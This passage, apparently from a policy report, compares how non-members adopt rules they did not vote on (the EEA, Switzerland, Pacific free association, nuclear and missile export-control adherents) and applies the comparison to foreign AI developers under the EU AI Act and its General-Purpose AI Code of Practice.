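Article 102 requires the Joint Committee to add a new law as close as possible to the date the EU adopts it, so that both sides can apply it at the same time. If they cannot agree, they have six months to find another solution, such as recognising existing national laws as equivalent. The six months start when the matter reaches the committee or when the law enters into force in the EU, whichever is later.

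If that fails, the part of the annex that the new law directly affects is provisionally suspended after another six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. A government that refuses therefore has at least a year before it loses anything, and people and firms keep rights they have already acquired. Suspension comes sooner when a country refuses at the parliamentary stage. Under Article 103, it takes effect one month after the country announces that it will not ratify a decision its government has already accepted, but never before the law applies in the EU.

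In more than thirty years the EU has never suspended part of an annex in this way. One reason is that nobody knows in advance how much a suspension would cover. The "affected part" could mean a few older directives or a whole field such as financial services, and the Joint Committee has to assess which. A Norwegian bank deciding whether to lobby against a new capital rule cannot tell whether Norway would be risking only that rule or its access to the European banking market.

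Refusal is also discouraged because the three countries act together. If Norway refused a law, the affected part of the agreement would be suspended for Iceland and Liechtenstein too, which may have wanted the law. The EU also has reasons to avoid suspension, which would create barriers for its own exporters and remove older rules that it wants its neighbours to keep.

### Norway and the third postal directive

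The clearest refusal concerned the EU's third postal directive, adopted in February 2008. Two earlier directives had opened most of the postal market to competition. The third ended the remaining monopolies, which in Norway meant that the state company Posten would lose its exclusive right to deliver letters weighing less than 50 grams.

Postal unions and many rural politicians feared that competitors would take the profitable city routes and leave Posten unable to afford the unprofitable ones. They wanted to protect uniform prices and frequent deliveries across a long, thinly populated country. The directive allowed governments to guarantee a basic service and pay for it, but opponents doubted that future governments would keep paying. The Labour Party governed in coalition with the smaller Centre Party and Socialist Left, which both opposed the directive. Labour's leaders were willing to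 accept it, but in April 2011 the party congress voted to reject it.

Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the EU on 23 May 2011 that Norway did not want the third postal directive in the EEA Agreement. EU officials pressed Norway to reconsider but suspended no part of the agreement. Suspending the two earlier postal directives, the most obvious option, would have released Norway from obligations to keep its postal market open, which was the opposite of what the EU wanted.

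The refusal ended when a new Conservative-led coalition government, elected in September 2013, told the EU that Norway would adopt the directive. The Storting passed a new Postal Services Act in 2015, and Posten's monopoly ended on 1 January 2016.

Norway therefore kept its monopoly for five years after the deadline for most EU members, and Norwegian voters influenced the outcome as much as anyone in Brussels. The right to refuse had a real effect in this case, but the EU had little reason to retaliate, since few European companies were waiting to deliver light letters in northern Norway. It would have more reason if the three countries refused a law that its own firms had to follow at great expense.

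### Delay in place of refusal

Between May 2025 and May 2026 the Joint Committee added 640 EU acts to the Agreement. This is the sum of 252 acts reported in the minutes of the EEA Council (2026), the twice-yearly meeting of ministers from both sides, and 388 in the Joint Committee's later progress report. Many of the acts are minor, such as limits on cadmium in food. The three countries also take part in 15 EU programmes and 19 decentralised EU agencies, and have agreed to pay €3.268 billion to 15 of the EU's poorer members for 2021 to 2028.

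According to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026), 595 acts that should already have applied in the EU were not yet in the EEA Agreement on 8 April 2026. This backlog had fallen to 556 by 5 June. The ministry points out that a country outside the EU will always have some backlog, and 214 of the acts outstanding in April were less than six months late. But the list of unresolved cases also includes a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food.

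A 23-year delay is hard to tell from a refusal. It lets a government avoid a domestic fight without openly rejecting the law, and it lets the EU avoid deciding whether to punish anyone. Counting only formal refusals therefore understates how often the three countries resist, though counting the whole backlog would overstate it, since much of the delay comes from translation, legal adjustments and long queues in ministries.

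Norway's need for goodwill from the EU may put more pressure on it to adopt rules promptly than Article 102 does. At a meeting of parliamentarians in May 2026, a Commission representative criticised the backlog, particularly in energy, according to Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), a briefing for Norwegian MPs. He especially criticised late national approvals, which had left 26 decisions past their six-month limit. Norway also wants to join EU projects that the Agreement does not cover. The Norwegian government's *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* acknowledges that this depends on member states seeing an advantage in including Norway, and lists reducing the backlog as one way to persuade them.

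Following the rules does not guarantee access to the market either. In November 2025 the Commission restricted imports of ferro-alloys, which are used to make steel, including those from Norway and Iceland. It relied on Article 112, which permits emergency safeguards. Iceland's foreign minister, Þorgerður Katrín Gunnarsdóttir, protested that the EU had never used the article before and that Icelandic producers followed the same rules as their EU competitors. The economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, replied that the Agreement allows safeguards, that the three countries are outside the EU's common trade policy, and that the EU had exempted them from its steel restrictions. Both had a point, but the dispute is close to the hold-up problem that McLaren described, since Iceland had built an industry around a market whose terms the EU could change.

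### What Norway's own reviews concluded

Norway has twice asked an expert committee to examine its agreements with the EU. The first committee, led by the law professor Fredrik Sejersted, published *Outside and Inside* (NOU 2012:2) in January 2012. The committee estimated that Norway had taken on roughly three-quarters of the EU law that applies to a full member, counting agreements on borders and policing as well as the EEA. It found that the agreements had on the whole served Norway's economic and political interests well.

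Its verdict on democracy was much harsher. The committee considered the lack of a vote the most problematic feature of the relationship, and it found that Norway had no significant influence on the decisions that bound it. It also said that Norwegian politicians debated EU laws little and late, because there was usually nothing left to decide by the time a law reached the Storting. As a result, it said, voters found it hard to hold anyone responsible.

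The second committee, led by Line Eldring, delivered *Norway and the EEA* (NOU 2024:7) in April 2024. Britain had left the EU by then, so the committee could compare the EEA with Britain's trade agreement as well as Switzerland's and Canada's. It concluded that none of these would serve Norway as well as the EEA. It accepted that the democratic deficit remained, and it wanted Norway to get involved earlier, while the Commission is still drafting rules, and to reduce the backlog.

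This advice makes sense for a country that intends to stay in the EEA without joining the EU, because lobbying early is the only influence the Agreement reliably offers. Even so, a small civil service cannot follow every proposal in Brussels. The committee's mandate did not include EU membership, so its support for the EEA means only that it preferred the EEA to other arrangements outside the EU, none of which comes with a vote on EU rules.

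### The AI Act's slow path north

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In early November 2026 the Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement, and Norway had no AI law of its own.

In the summer of 2025, Norway's government sent out a draft law that would make the EU's AI Act Norwegian law. It planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026, but the plan was delayed. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reports that Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, aimed to put a bill to the Storting, Norway's parliament, in spring 2027. She said the timing depended partly on talks with the EU about adaptations and about adding the Act to the EEA Agreement. The Storting will have to consent because the Act requires changes to Norwegian law and affects the budget, according to a ministry assessment on Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU laws.

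Meanwhile, EU amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Norway opened a consultation on those amendments on 30 October (Teige, 2026, *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*). The amendments were already law in the EU by then, but the Act itself did not yet apply in Norway. The postponement does help the Norwegian government in one respect, because a bill in spring 2027 could still pass before the high-risk duties begin in the EU.

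Norwegian companies whose AI systems are used in the EU already have to follow the AI Act there to have access to that market, even though the Storting has yet to approve the Act's adoption under the EEA Agreement. Users in Norway miss out on some protections in the meantime. Since August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but no such duty applies in Norway yet.

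The adaptations probably have to address a new version of the two-pillar problem. The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, and it has been able to fine their providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If a Norwegian company trained such a model, either the EFTA Surveillance Authority would need matching powers or Norway would have to accept decisions from the Commission. The Surveillance Authority could sign drafts prepared by the Commission's AI specialists, as it does with ESMA's drafts. None of the leading frontier developers is based in the three countries, so for now the question is mostly constitutional.

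The Act also created an AI Board, which helps the Commission and national authorities apply the rules consistently. Each EU member has one representative on it. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein appear to attend as observers, but they have no vote, and until the Act is added to the Agreement they have no treaty right to a seat. Adding it would probably give them the same position as on the Data Protection Board, where they can speak and have their views recorded. Countries outside the EEA can also be observers. Moldova, a candidate for EU membership, became one in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

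### Trading the position for a vote

The three countries could get a vote by joining the EU. Iceland applied in 2009 and suspended its talks in 2013. On 29 August 2026, its voters decided against resuming them by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Mint's *'Fishing, sovereignty and economic policy'*. Turnout was 82.6%, according to Outlook India's *Icelanders Reject Bid To Reopen EU Membership Negotiations*. The prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, supported new talks and said before the vote that a No would take the question off the agenda until her term ends in 2028. Norwegians rejected membership in 1972 and 1994, and Norway has not applied since.

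Fishing was one of the strongest arguments against EU membership in Iceland's vote, because the EEA leaves Iceland in control of its waters and the EU's common fisheries policy might not. Opponents also argued that Iceland already had many of the economic benefits of membership. The vote therefore doesn't show that Icelanders are content to have no say in the rules they adopt.

A vote would also give Iceland less influence than it might appear. Most single-market laws need the support of 55% of the EU's governments, representing 65% of its people. Iceland has less than 0.1% of the EU's population, and it would probably get six of the more than 700 seats in the European Parliament. It would gain a seat in every negotiation and the chance to trade its support for favours elsewhere, which small members do well, but it would give up the formal right to refuse. If Norway had been an EU member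 when the EU adopted the postal directive in 2008, it could have argued and voted against it. But if the other governments had outvoted it, Norway would have had no right to refuse, and Posten would still have lost its monopoly.

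## Switzerland, Pacific associated states and export-control adherents

After voting against joining the EEA in 1992, Switzerland negotiated access to the EU's market one sector at a time. Most of its agreements let it keep an old rule for as long as it likes after EU law changes. But the Schengen association agreement, which opened its borders, can end if Switzerland refuses a single new rule.

### Swiss agreements that stand still

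The first seven agreements date from 1999 and cover subjects such as the free movement of people, air and land transport, and the recognition of each side's product tests. Most use static adoption. When the EU changes a law that an agreement refers to, a joint committee can update the agreement, but only if both sides consent.

On paper this protects Switzerland better than the EEA protects Norway. But the EU can also refuse an update, as it did for medical devices in 2021. On 26 May that year, a new EU regulation on medical devices began to apply, and the Swiss government broke off talks on a treaty that would have introduced dynamic adoption. The EU declined to update the agreement on product tests to match the regulation, so Swiss devices lost their automatic acceptance in the EU. Manufacturers had to appoint representatives there and relabel their products. The trade association Swiss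 Medtech put the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year after that.

Under static adoption, a country's duties stay the same, but the access it gets in return loses value each time the other side changes its rules. Switzerland can't easily drop an outdated agreement, because terminating any one of the seven ends them all.

### Risking Schengen over a gun law

Switzerland agreed in 2004 to associate itself with Schengen, the area in which European countries have abolished routine border checks. Swiss officials take part in discussions of new Schengen laws but have no vote on them. Once the EU adopts one, Switzerland has 30 days to say whether it accepts, or up to two years if its parliament or voters have to approve. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the agreement ends unless a joint committee finds another solution within 90 days. Termination takes effect three months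 later.

Gun owners put this clause to its first serious test. After the Paris attacks of 2015, the EU tightened its firearms directive, mainly for semi-automatic weapons with large magazines. Many Swiss soldiers keep their rifles when they leave the army, and Swiss negotiators secured an exemption for this practice before the EU adopted the changes in 2017. Sport shooters who bought such weapons would have to show, after five and ten years, that they belonged to a club or shot regularly. Shooting associations objected anyway and collected enough signatures to force a referendum.

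On 19 May 2019, 63.7% of voters accepted the new gun rules. The government had warned that if they voted No, Switzerland could lose its place in Schengen and in the linked system for handling asylum claims. It had earlier estimated that losing both would cost up to 10.7 billion francs a year. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of the rules themselves. In May 2022 they faced the same choice over paying more towards Frontex, the EU's border agency, and 71.5% voted Yes.

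A penalty this large works as long as each new rule is a small burden compared with the value of the whole agreement. It would work badly for a rule that Swiss voters found unacceptable, because the EU would then lose a cooperative neighbour over one law. The joint committee could look for a compromise, but it would have only three months, and both sides would have to agree.

### The package Switzerland has not yet approved

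The two sides signed a new set of agreements on 2 March 2026 that would create an arrangement between these extremes. The package contains 18 agreements and protocols, 94 EU legal acts and two joint declarations, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*. Dynamic adoption would apply to free movement, air and land transport and product tests, and to new agreements on electricity and food safety. In return, Swiss experts would gain decision-shaping rights in these fields. Some Swiss rules would be exempt. For example, Switzerland would not have to adopt EU changes that weakened its protection against wage undercutting.

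Each new EU act would still need a decision by a joint committee. If the act required a change to Swiss law, opponents could collect 50,000 signatures and force a referendum, as they can now.

If Switzerland refused an act, the joint committee would first try to settle the dispute. If the committee failed, either side could go to an arbitration tribunal. According to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* (2026), a tribunal that needed to know what an EU law means would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice and then decide the case itself. If Switzerland lost and still refused, the EU could take compensation measures, such as suspending part of one of the market agreements. These would have to be proportionate, and Switzerland could ask the tribunal to check that they were.

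The advantage over the Schengen clause is that Switzerland could refuse a rule and face only a limited penalty. Swiss voters might, for instance, reject an EU rule on lorries and accept losing some market access. The EU could also penalise Switzerland without wrecking the relationship, so both Swiss refusals and EU retaliation might become more frequent. Nobody knows yet what the tribunal would consider proportionate. The tribunal would decide the case, but the EU's own court would have the final say on what EU law means, even though the EU is a party to the dispute. Opponents in the Swiss upper house argued that this would place Switzerland under the EU's jurisdiction and weaken its voters' rights. The Swiss People's Party, the country's largest, calls the package a "treaty of submission".

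At the end of November 2026 the package was still not in force. The European Parliament had consented on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, but the EU's governments still had to conclude it. The Swiss Senate had voted 29 to 15 to take it up. According to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026), the Senate then backed much of the package but toughened the rules on immigration. It left the electricity agreement for later. The lower house was due to start its debate in December. Swiss voters will probably not decide before 2028, according to Blick's *EU-Kommissar rät Schweiz zu schnellem Abschluss*.

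Parliament also has to decide what majority the EU deal would need in a referendum. The government proposed an optional referendum, which requires only a majority of voters. The Senate wants to require a majority of the cantons as well (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal*, 2026), and two committees of the lower house disagree over whether to do so (Le News, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026). Requiring a cantonal majority would make the deal much harder to pass (Rigendinger, *Cantonal majority*, 2026). In 1992, only 50.3% of voters opposed joining the EEA, but the cantons opposed it by 16 votes to 7.

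If Switzerland votes No, the old agreements will continue, but EU commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told Swiss journalists to expect their "erosion", according to Blick. Medical-device makers have already experienced this erosion. Some Swiss voters may therefore support dynamic adoption because static adoption has stopped working for them, and the vote count would then overstate how willingly they consented.

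### Free association in the Pacific

Five Pacific countries make their own domestic laws but leave much or all of their defence to a larger state that once administered them. They are in "free association" with it, a status that the UN General Assembly defined in Resolution 1541 of 1960 as one of three ways for a colony to reach full self-government. (The others are independence and integration into another state.)

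Principle VII of the resolution sets out the tests. The people of the territory must choose association freely, through "informed and democratic processes". They must keep the freedom to change their status later by democratic means, so an arrangement that the larger state tried to make permanent would fail. They must be able to write their own internal constitution without outside interference.

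The Cook Islands, with about 15,000 people, entered free association with New Zealand in 1965. Niue, with fewer than 2,000, followed in 1974 after a referendum. Their people are New Zealand citizens and can live and work there. New Zealand's parliament cannot legislate for either country without its consent, and both conduct their own diplomacy. Yet the Acts that set up their constitutions leave New Zealand with "responsibilities" for their external affairs and defence. The Cook Islands' Act requires New Zealand to consult before it exercises them, but does not specify whether New Zealand may then overrule the Cook Islands.

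Niue's Act makes New Zealand responsible for giving it the economic and administrative help it needs, a protection the Cook Islands lack. Either country can leave its association with New Zealand if two-thirds of its parliament and two-thirds of those voting in a referendum agree, and New Zealand cannot veto the decision.

The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau have treaties with the United States called Compacts of Free Association. All three are independent members of the UN and run their own foreign policy. The United States has full authority over their defence and can keep other countries' armed forces out. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia must also refrain from anything that the United States decides, after consulting them, is incompatible with that authority. In exchange, citizens of all three countries can live and work in the United States without a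 visa, and their governments receive funding, for which Congress approved $7.1 billion over 20 years in 2024.

The compacts fit Principle VII less well than New Zealand's arrangements do. The Marshall Islands or Micronesia could end its compact after a popular vote, but the American right to exclude other militaries would continue until both sides agreed to end it. In Palau, the problem was how the compact was approved. The country's constitution required 75% approval for any agreement that let in nuclear weapons or materials. In seven votes between 1983 and 1990, a majority backed the compact but fell short of that threshold. Palauans then lowered the threshold to a simple majority and approved the compact in 1993. The United States did not impose the compact, since most voters favoured it every time, but a minority protected by the constitution lost that protection after blocking the compact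 seven times.

### The Cook Islands' agreements with China

New Zealand and the Cook Islands went nearly sixty years without settling what "consultation" required. The question became urgent in late 2024, when they fell out over the Cook Islands' shipping registry and its plan for a separate passport. AP's *New Zealand and Cook Islands sign a defense pact* (2026) reports that the Cook Islands' prime minister, Mark Brown, shelved the passport plan after New Zealand, in his words, "bared its teeth".

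In February 2025 Brown went to Beijing and signed a comprehensive strategic partnership with China. It covered areas including deep-sea minerals, infrastructure and scholarships, and had no explicit security provisions. He refused to show New Zealand the text beforehand, saying that the existing arrangements did not oblige him to. New Zealand considered his refusal a breach of free association, according to RANE's *New Zealand Cook Islands countries sign defense and security declaration* (2026).

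New Zealand paused NZ$18.2 million of development funding to the Cook Islands in June 2025 but left citizenship and defence alone. AP notes that the frozen money was a fairly small part of what New Zealand gives. The Cook Islands could manage a cut of that size. Brown later told his parliament that public debt had fallen from 37.6% of GDP in 2022 to 16.4% in 2025, and that the country did not depend on outside subsidy. Even so, the freeze lasted until he signed a new agreement.

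That agreement is the *Declaration on Defence and Security between New Zealand and the Cook Islands*, dated 1 April 2026. The Cook Islands must now give early and full notice of anything that "either Partner judges" could affect New Zealand's defence responsibilities, so New Zealand can decide on its own that a matter calls for notice. The Cook Islands must also turn to New Zealand first for help in many fields, including defence, ports, banking, energy and satellites. Neither side may make deals with third parties that would undermine the declaration.

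For its part, New Zealand promised to remain the Cook Islands' main security partner, to do more for the country's defence and to tell it about security matters that affect it. The resumed funding came to NZ$29.8 million, according to PINA's *Cook Islands and New Zealand sign defence and security pact* (2026). Brown (2026), in *Parliament Ministerial Statement by Prime Minister Hon. Mark Brown*, presented the declaration as proof that his country deals with New Zealand "as a self-governing state in free association, not as a dependent".

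The text partly supports him. It recognises the Cook Islands' own foreign policy "subject to the constitutional limits of free association", but it neither defines those limits nor sets up a tribunal to interpret them. New Zealand's government describes the declaration's contents as "political commitments", according to Scoop's *New Zealand And Cook Islands Sign Defence & Security Declaration*. Both leaders declined to say what the declaration meant for the China partnership, and Brown maintained that it did not affect his country's other pacts.

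Relations have improved since. In May 2026 New Zealand consulted the Cook Islands on a review of its own defence plans, the first such visit under the declaration, according to the Cook Islands Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Immigration's *Cook Islands Engages with New Zealand on Defence Capability Plan* (2026). In August the leaders of New Zealand, the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau (a New Zealand territory) met as a group for the first time, at the suggestion of Niue's prime minister, according to News Wire's *Luxon hosts the first Realm leaders meeting with Cook Islands* (2026). On 1 September the United States and New Zealand announced that they would put US$50 million and NZ$17.5 million respectively towards a major upgrade of a Second World War port on the Cook Islands atoll of Penrhyn. The Straits Times' *New Zealand, US to fund Cook Islands port upgrade* (2026) quotes New Zealand's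 foreign minister, Winston Peters, as saying that relations were on their "best footing ever".

Brown's dealings with China probably helped his country get that attention. A rule-taker has a stronger bargaining position if it can turn to a rival power, and the money promised for the port far exceeds what New Zealand withheld. But Brown had to accept a wider duty to consult in exchange, and the two governments can still disagree about whether a particular deal crosses the line. The arrangement has lasted since 1965 partly because nobody had to define that line.

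### Following export rules from outside the group

Some governments follow rules on exporting dangerous technology without belonging to the groups that write them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 member governments, which agree on conditions for exporting nuclear materials and equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 and does the same for missiles, drones and their parts. Both decide by consensus, so every member has a veto. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences, and neither set is legally binding.

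To become an adherent to the MTCR, a government writes to the group's contact point at the French foreign ministry, committing itself to control everything on the MTCR's list according to its guidelines. This is dynamic adoption, since the commitment covers later changes to the list and guidelines. In return, the members brief the government and invite it to technical meetings, but it has no part in their decisions. To adhere to the NSG, a government declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, that it will follow the NSG's guidelines.

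India is the most revealing case, because the NSG began as a response to its nuclear test in 1974. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep such weapons, so the NSG's rules shut it out of most nuclear trade. In a 2005 bargain with the United States, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors, maintain its moratorium on testing and follow both groups' guidelines. In September 2008 the NSG's members agreed to let suppliers sell to India's civilian programme.

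India gained uranium imports. Together with more mining at home, they helped raise its reactors from about half their capacity in 2008–09, when fuel was short, to nearly 80% three years later. India gained fewer foreign reactors than it had hoped, partly because a 2010 law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

India still lacks a vote. The 2008 decision asked the NSG's chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, which amounts to decision-shaping. In 2011 the members tightened the conditions for selling technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and made membership of the NPT one of them. India objected that this took back part of what it had gained three years earlier. The United States and France replied that India's exemption still stood, so it is unclear how much India lost. But by then India had already opened its reactors to inspectors, or promised to,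 and could not easily withdraw, which is another example of the hold-up problem. India applied to join the NSG in 2016, but China has blocked the application, arguing that members should belong to the NPT.

India joined the MTCR in 2016, after years of following its rules, and has a veto there. Adherence can therefore be a step towards membership, though India's size and American support make its case a poor guide for smaller adherents.

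Neither group has inspectors to check exporters or a set scale of penalties. If India tested another weapon, the NSG's members could meet to decide what to do, and American law would cut off nuclear exports from the United States. Adherence has lasted without stronger enforcement mainly because it requires little that adherents dislike. India did not want its neighbours to acquire nuclear technology and already controlled its exports tightly before 2008. This is Barrett's point about undemanding treaties, so the export-control groups are weak evidence that governments will keep following demanding rules they had no vote on.

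### The four designs compared

| | EEA | Switzerland | Pacific free association | Export-control adherents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | Single market | Single market; open borders | Defence, money, the right to live and work in the larger state | Access to technology and fuel; acceptance as a responsible supplier |
| Say | Decision-shaping; must consent to each act | Decision-shaping in Schengen and under the 2026 package; referendums | Consultation on defence; full control of domestic law | Briefings or consultation |
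| Rule updating | Dynamic | Static in most older agreements; dynamic in Schengen and the 2026 package | Few written rules; disputes over what the old ones require | Dynamic, by the adherent's own declaration |
| Supervisor | EFTA Surveillance Authority and EFTA Court | Swiss authorities; the 2026 package would add arbitration | None; the governments judge for themselves | None for exports; national licensing offices |
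| Penalty for refusal | Suspension of the affected part | Older agreements: no update; Schengen: termination; 2026 package: proportionate measures | None fixed; New Zealand paused aid | None fixed; suppliers may stop selling |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice | Six months' notice; the seven 1999 agreements end together | Referendum; some American military rights continue | Withdrawal of the declaration at any time |

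All four arrangements have lasted for decades (the Swiss package is too new to count), but few of the rule-makers have imposed the full penalty. The EU has not suspended part of the EEA or ended Swiss access to Schengen, and New Zealand froze only some of its aid. The rule-takers mostly gave way early, or the rule-makers settled for less than they could have demanded.

### What companies could copy

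A regulator and an AI developer could write several of these features into a licence or a contract. The Swiss package's proportionate penalties are probably the most useful. A regulator that can only ban a developer may hesitate to act over a skipped test. It might act more readily if it could suspend a single product and an independent panel checked that the response was fair. Adherence by letter is even easier to copy. A developer outside a standards body could declare that it will follow the body's standard, including later versions, in exchange for early drafts and technical briefings. Governments can also attach conditions to the supply of AI chips, much as the NSG's members did with uranium.

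The weakness of static adoption would also apply to AI developers. A developer that certified its model against last year's standard could lose customers who insist on this year's, even though its contract had not changed.

The referendums are much harder to transfer to AI developers. Swiss voters who accept an EU gun law will live under it themselves. A vote by a developer's shareholders would show that the owners agreed, but the people whom an unsafe model might injure would have had no vote. Principle VII protects peoples, and a company's staff and investors are not a people in that sense. A regulator can therefore refuse to let a developer renounce its safety duties while it still sells in the market, without denying anyone self-government. Unlike Norway, a company has no constitutional claim to its own supervisor, and a company that appointed its own would be checking itself.

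States also get more patience than most companies could expect. New Zealand cannot replace the Cook Islands with another country, and ties of citizenship and family would make a complete break painful. A regulator, by contrast, can close a small developer and let its customers buy from a competitor.

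## Market access: foreign developers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds foreign developers as soon as they offer a model to customers in the EU, even though they never sign anything agreeing to it. They can refuse its rules only by staying out of a market of about 450 million people. By contrast, Norway's parliament has to consent before the Act can apply there, and Swiss voters can turn down a European rule.

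### How the Act reaches a company abroad

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. A developer in Singapore with no staff in Europe would come under the Act if it let a firm in Lyon use its model over the internet.

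A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market there. Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires the representative to check that the developer has met its duties, keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, and cooperate with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The developer therefore pays a representative that may have to report it, but a representative that depends on its clients' fees has some reason not to look closely for violations.

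The representative gives the Commission a point of contact, but usually few assets to seize. Courts outside the EU rarely enforce another government's fines, so a developer with no money in Europe mainly risks losing access to the market. Regulators can block a service that the developer runs, but they can't recall model weights that people have already copied. In a data protection case in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the model weights that DeepSeek had published.

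### Duties, powers and fines

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. As Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises it, a developer has to prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. (A company that modifies someone else's model can take on these duties too, but only if the change is large enough.)

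Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models from theft and attack. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of New York's threshold, so the European duties reach smaller models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has very many users, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

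A developer that publishes a model's weights under an open licence is exempt from the documentation duties and need not appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

The duties began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The EU AI Act's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of up to €500 million, the maximum is about five times New York's largest fine, and above that it rises with turnover. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, ignoring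 a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

The condition for compliance set out earlier, p(F + L) ≥ c, gives a rough idea of how much this deters. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of at most €300 million. Suppose the Commission would never remove its models from the market. If skipping its duties saved the developer €100 million a year, the Commission would have to catch it at least one time in three to deter it. If skipping them saved €400 million, the fine could not deter it at all. The Act's force against a big developer therefore depends on whether the threat of removal is believable. Removal would hurt the European firms that use the model and anger Washington.

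### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are short and general. For example, the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" does not specify which tests a developer must run. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. Developers had no vote on the text, but they had generous opportunities to shape it because the chairs held separate workshops for them. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that most civil society organisations had much less opportunity. In the large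 online meetings, these organisations could do little more than submit questions and vote for other people's.

Critics also objected to the Code's content. The third draft, from March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers could choose to consider. That month, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy were the core of what developers must assess. Signatories of the final Code must always assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to rights when they look for other risks, but they judge for themselves whether the risks to rights are systemic. The critics got less than they wanted on this point, though the Commission can still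 disagree with a signatory's judgement.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires measures such as multi-factor authentication, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

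### Signing, refusing and what a refuser still owes

Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't exempt a developer from the EU AI Act. Under the Act, developers can rely on a code to show that they comply until a European technical standard replaces it. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Breaking the Code doesn't automatically break the law, because the Commission can fine a signatory only for infringing the Act itself.

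OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the Code. The list of signatories the Commission first published in August 2025 had about two dozen names, including Amazon and IBM but no major Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said the copyright rules went too far. Meta had refused the whole Code in July, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

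Meta did not sign the Code of Practice, but it must still meet every obligation in Articles 53 and 55. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither a code nor a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Similarly, xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it must find its own way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. A developer that refuses to sign avoids promising anything beyond the law and can argue that another test is as good as the Code's, but it faces more paperwork and less certainty about whether the Commission will agree.

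In practice, the Code may also set the standard for developers that refuse to sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for foreign developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right, a company that refused to sign has to show that it does roughly what the signatories do. Because it rejected the text, it is also poorly placed to argue over how the Code should be interpreted.

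### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), and Arab 48 reports that Chinese firms were among them. So the Commission treats Chinese developers as bound by the Act even though they did not sign the Code.

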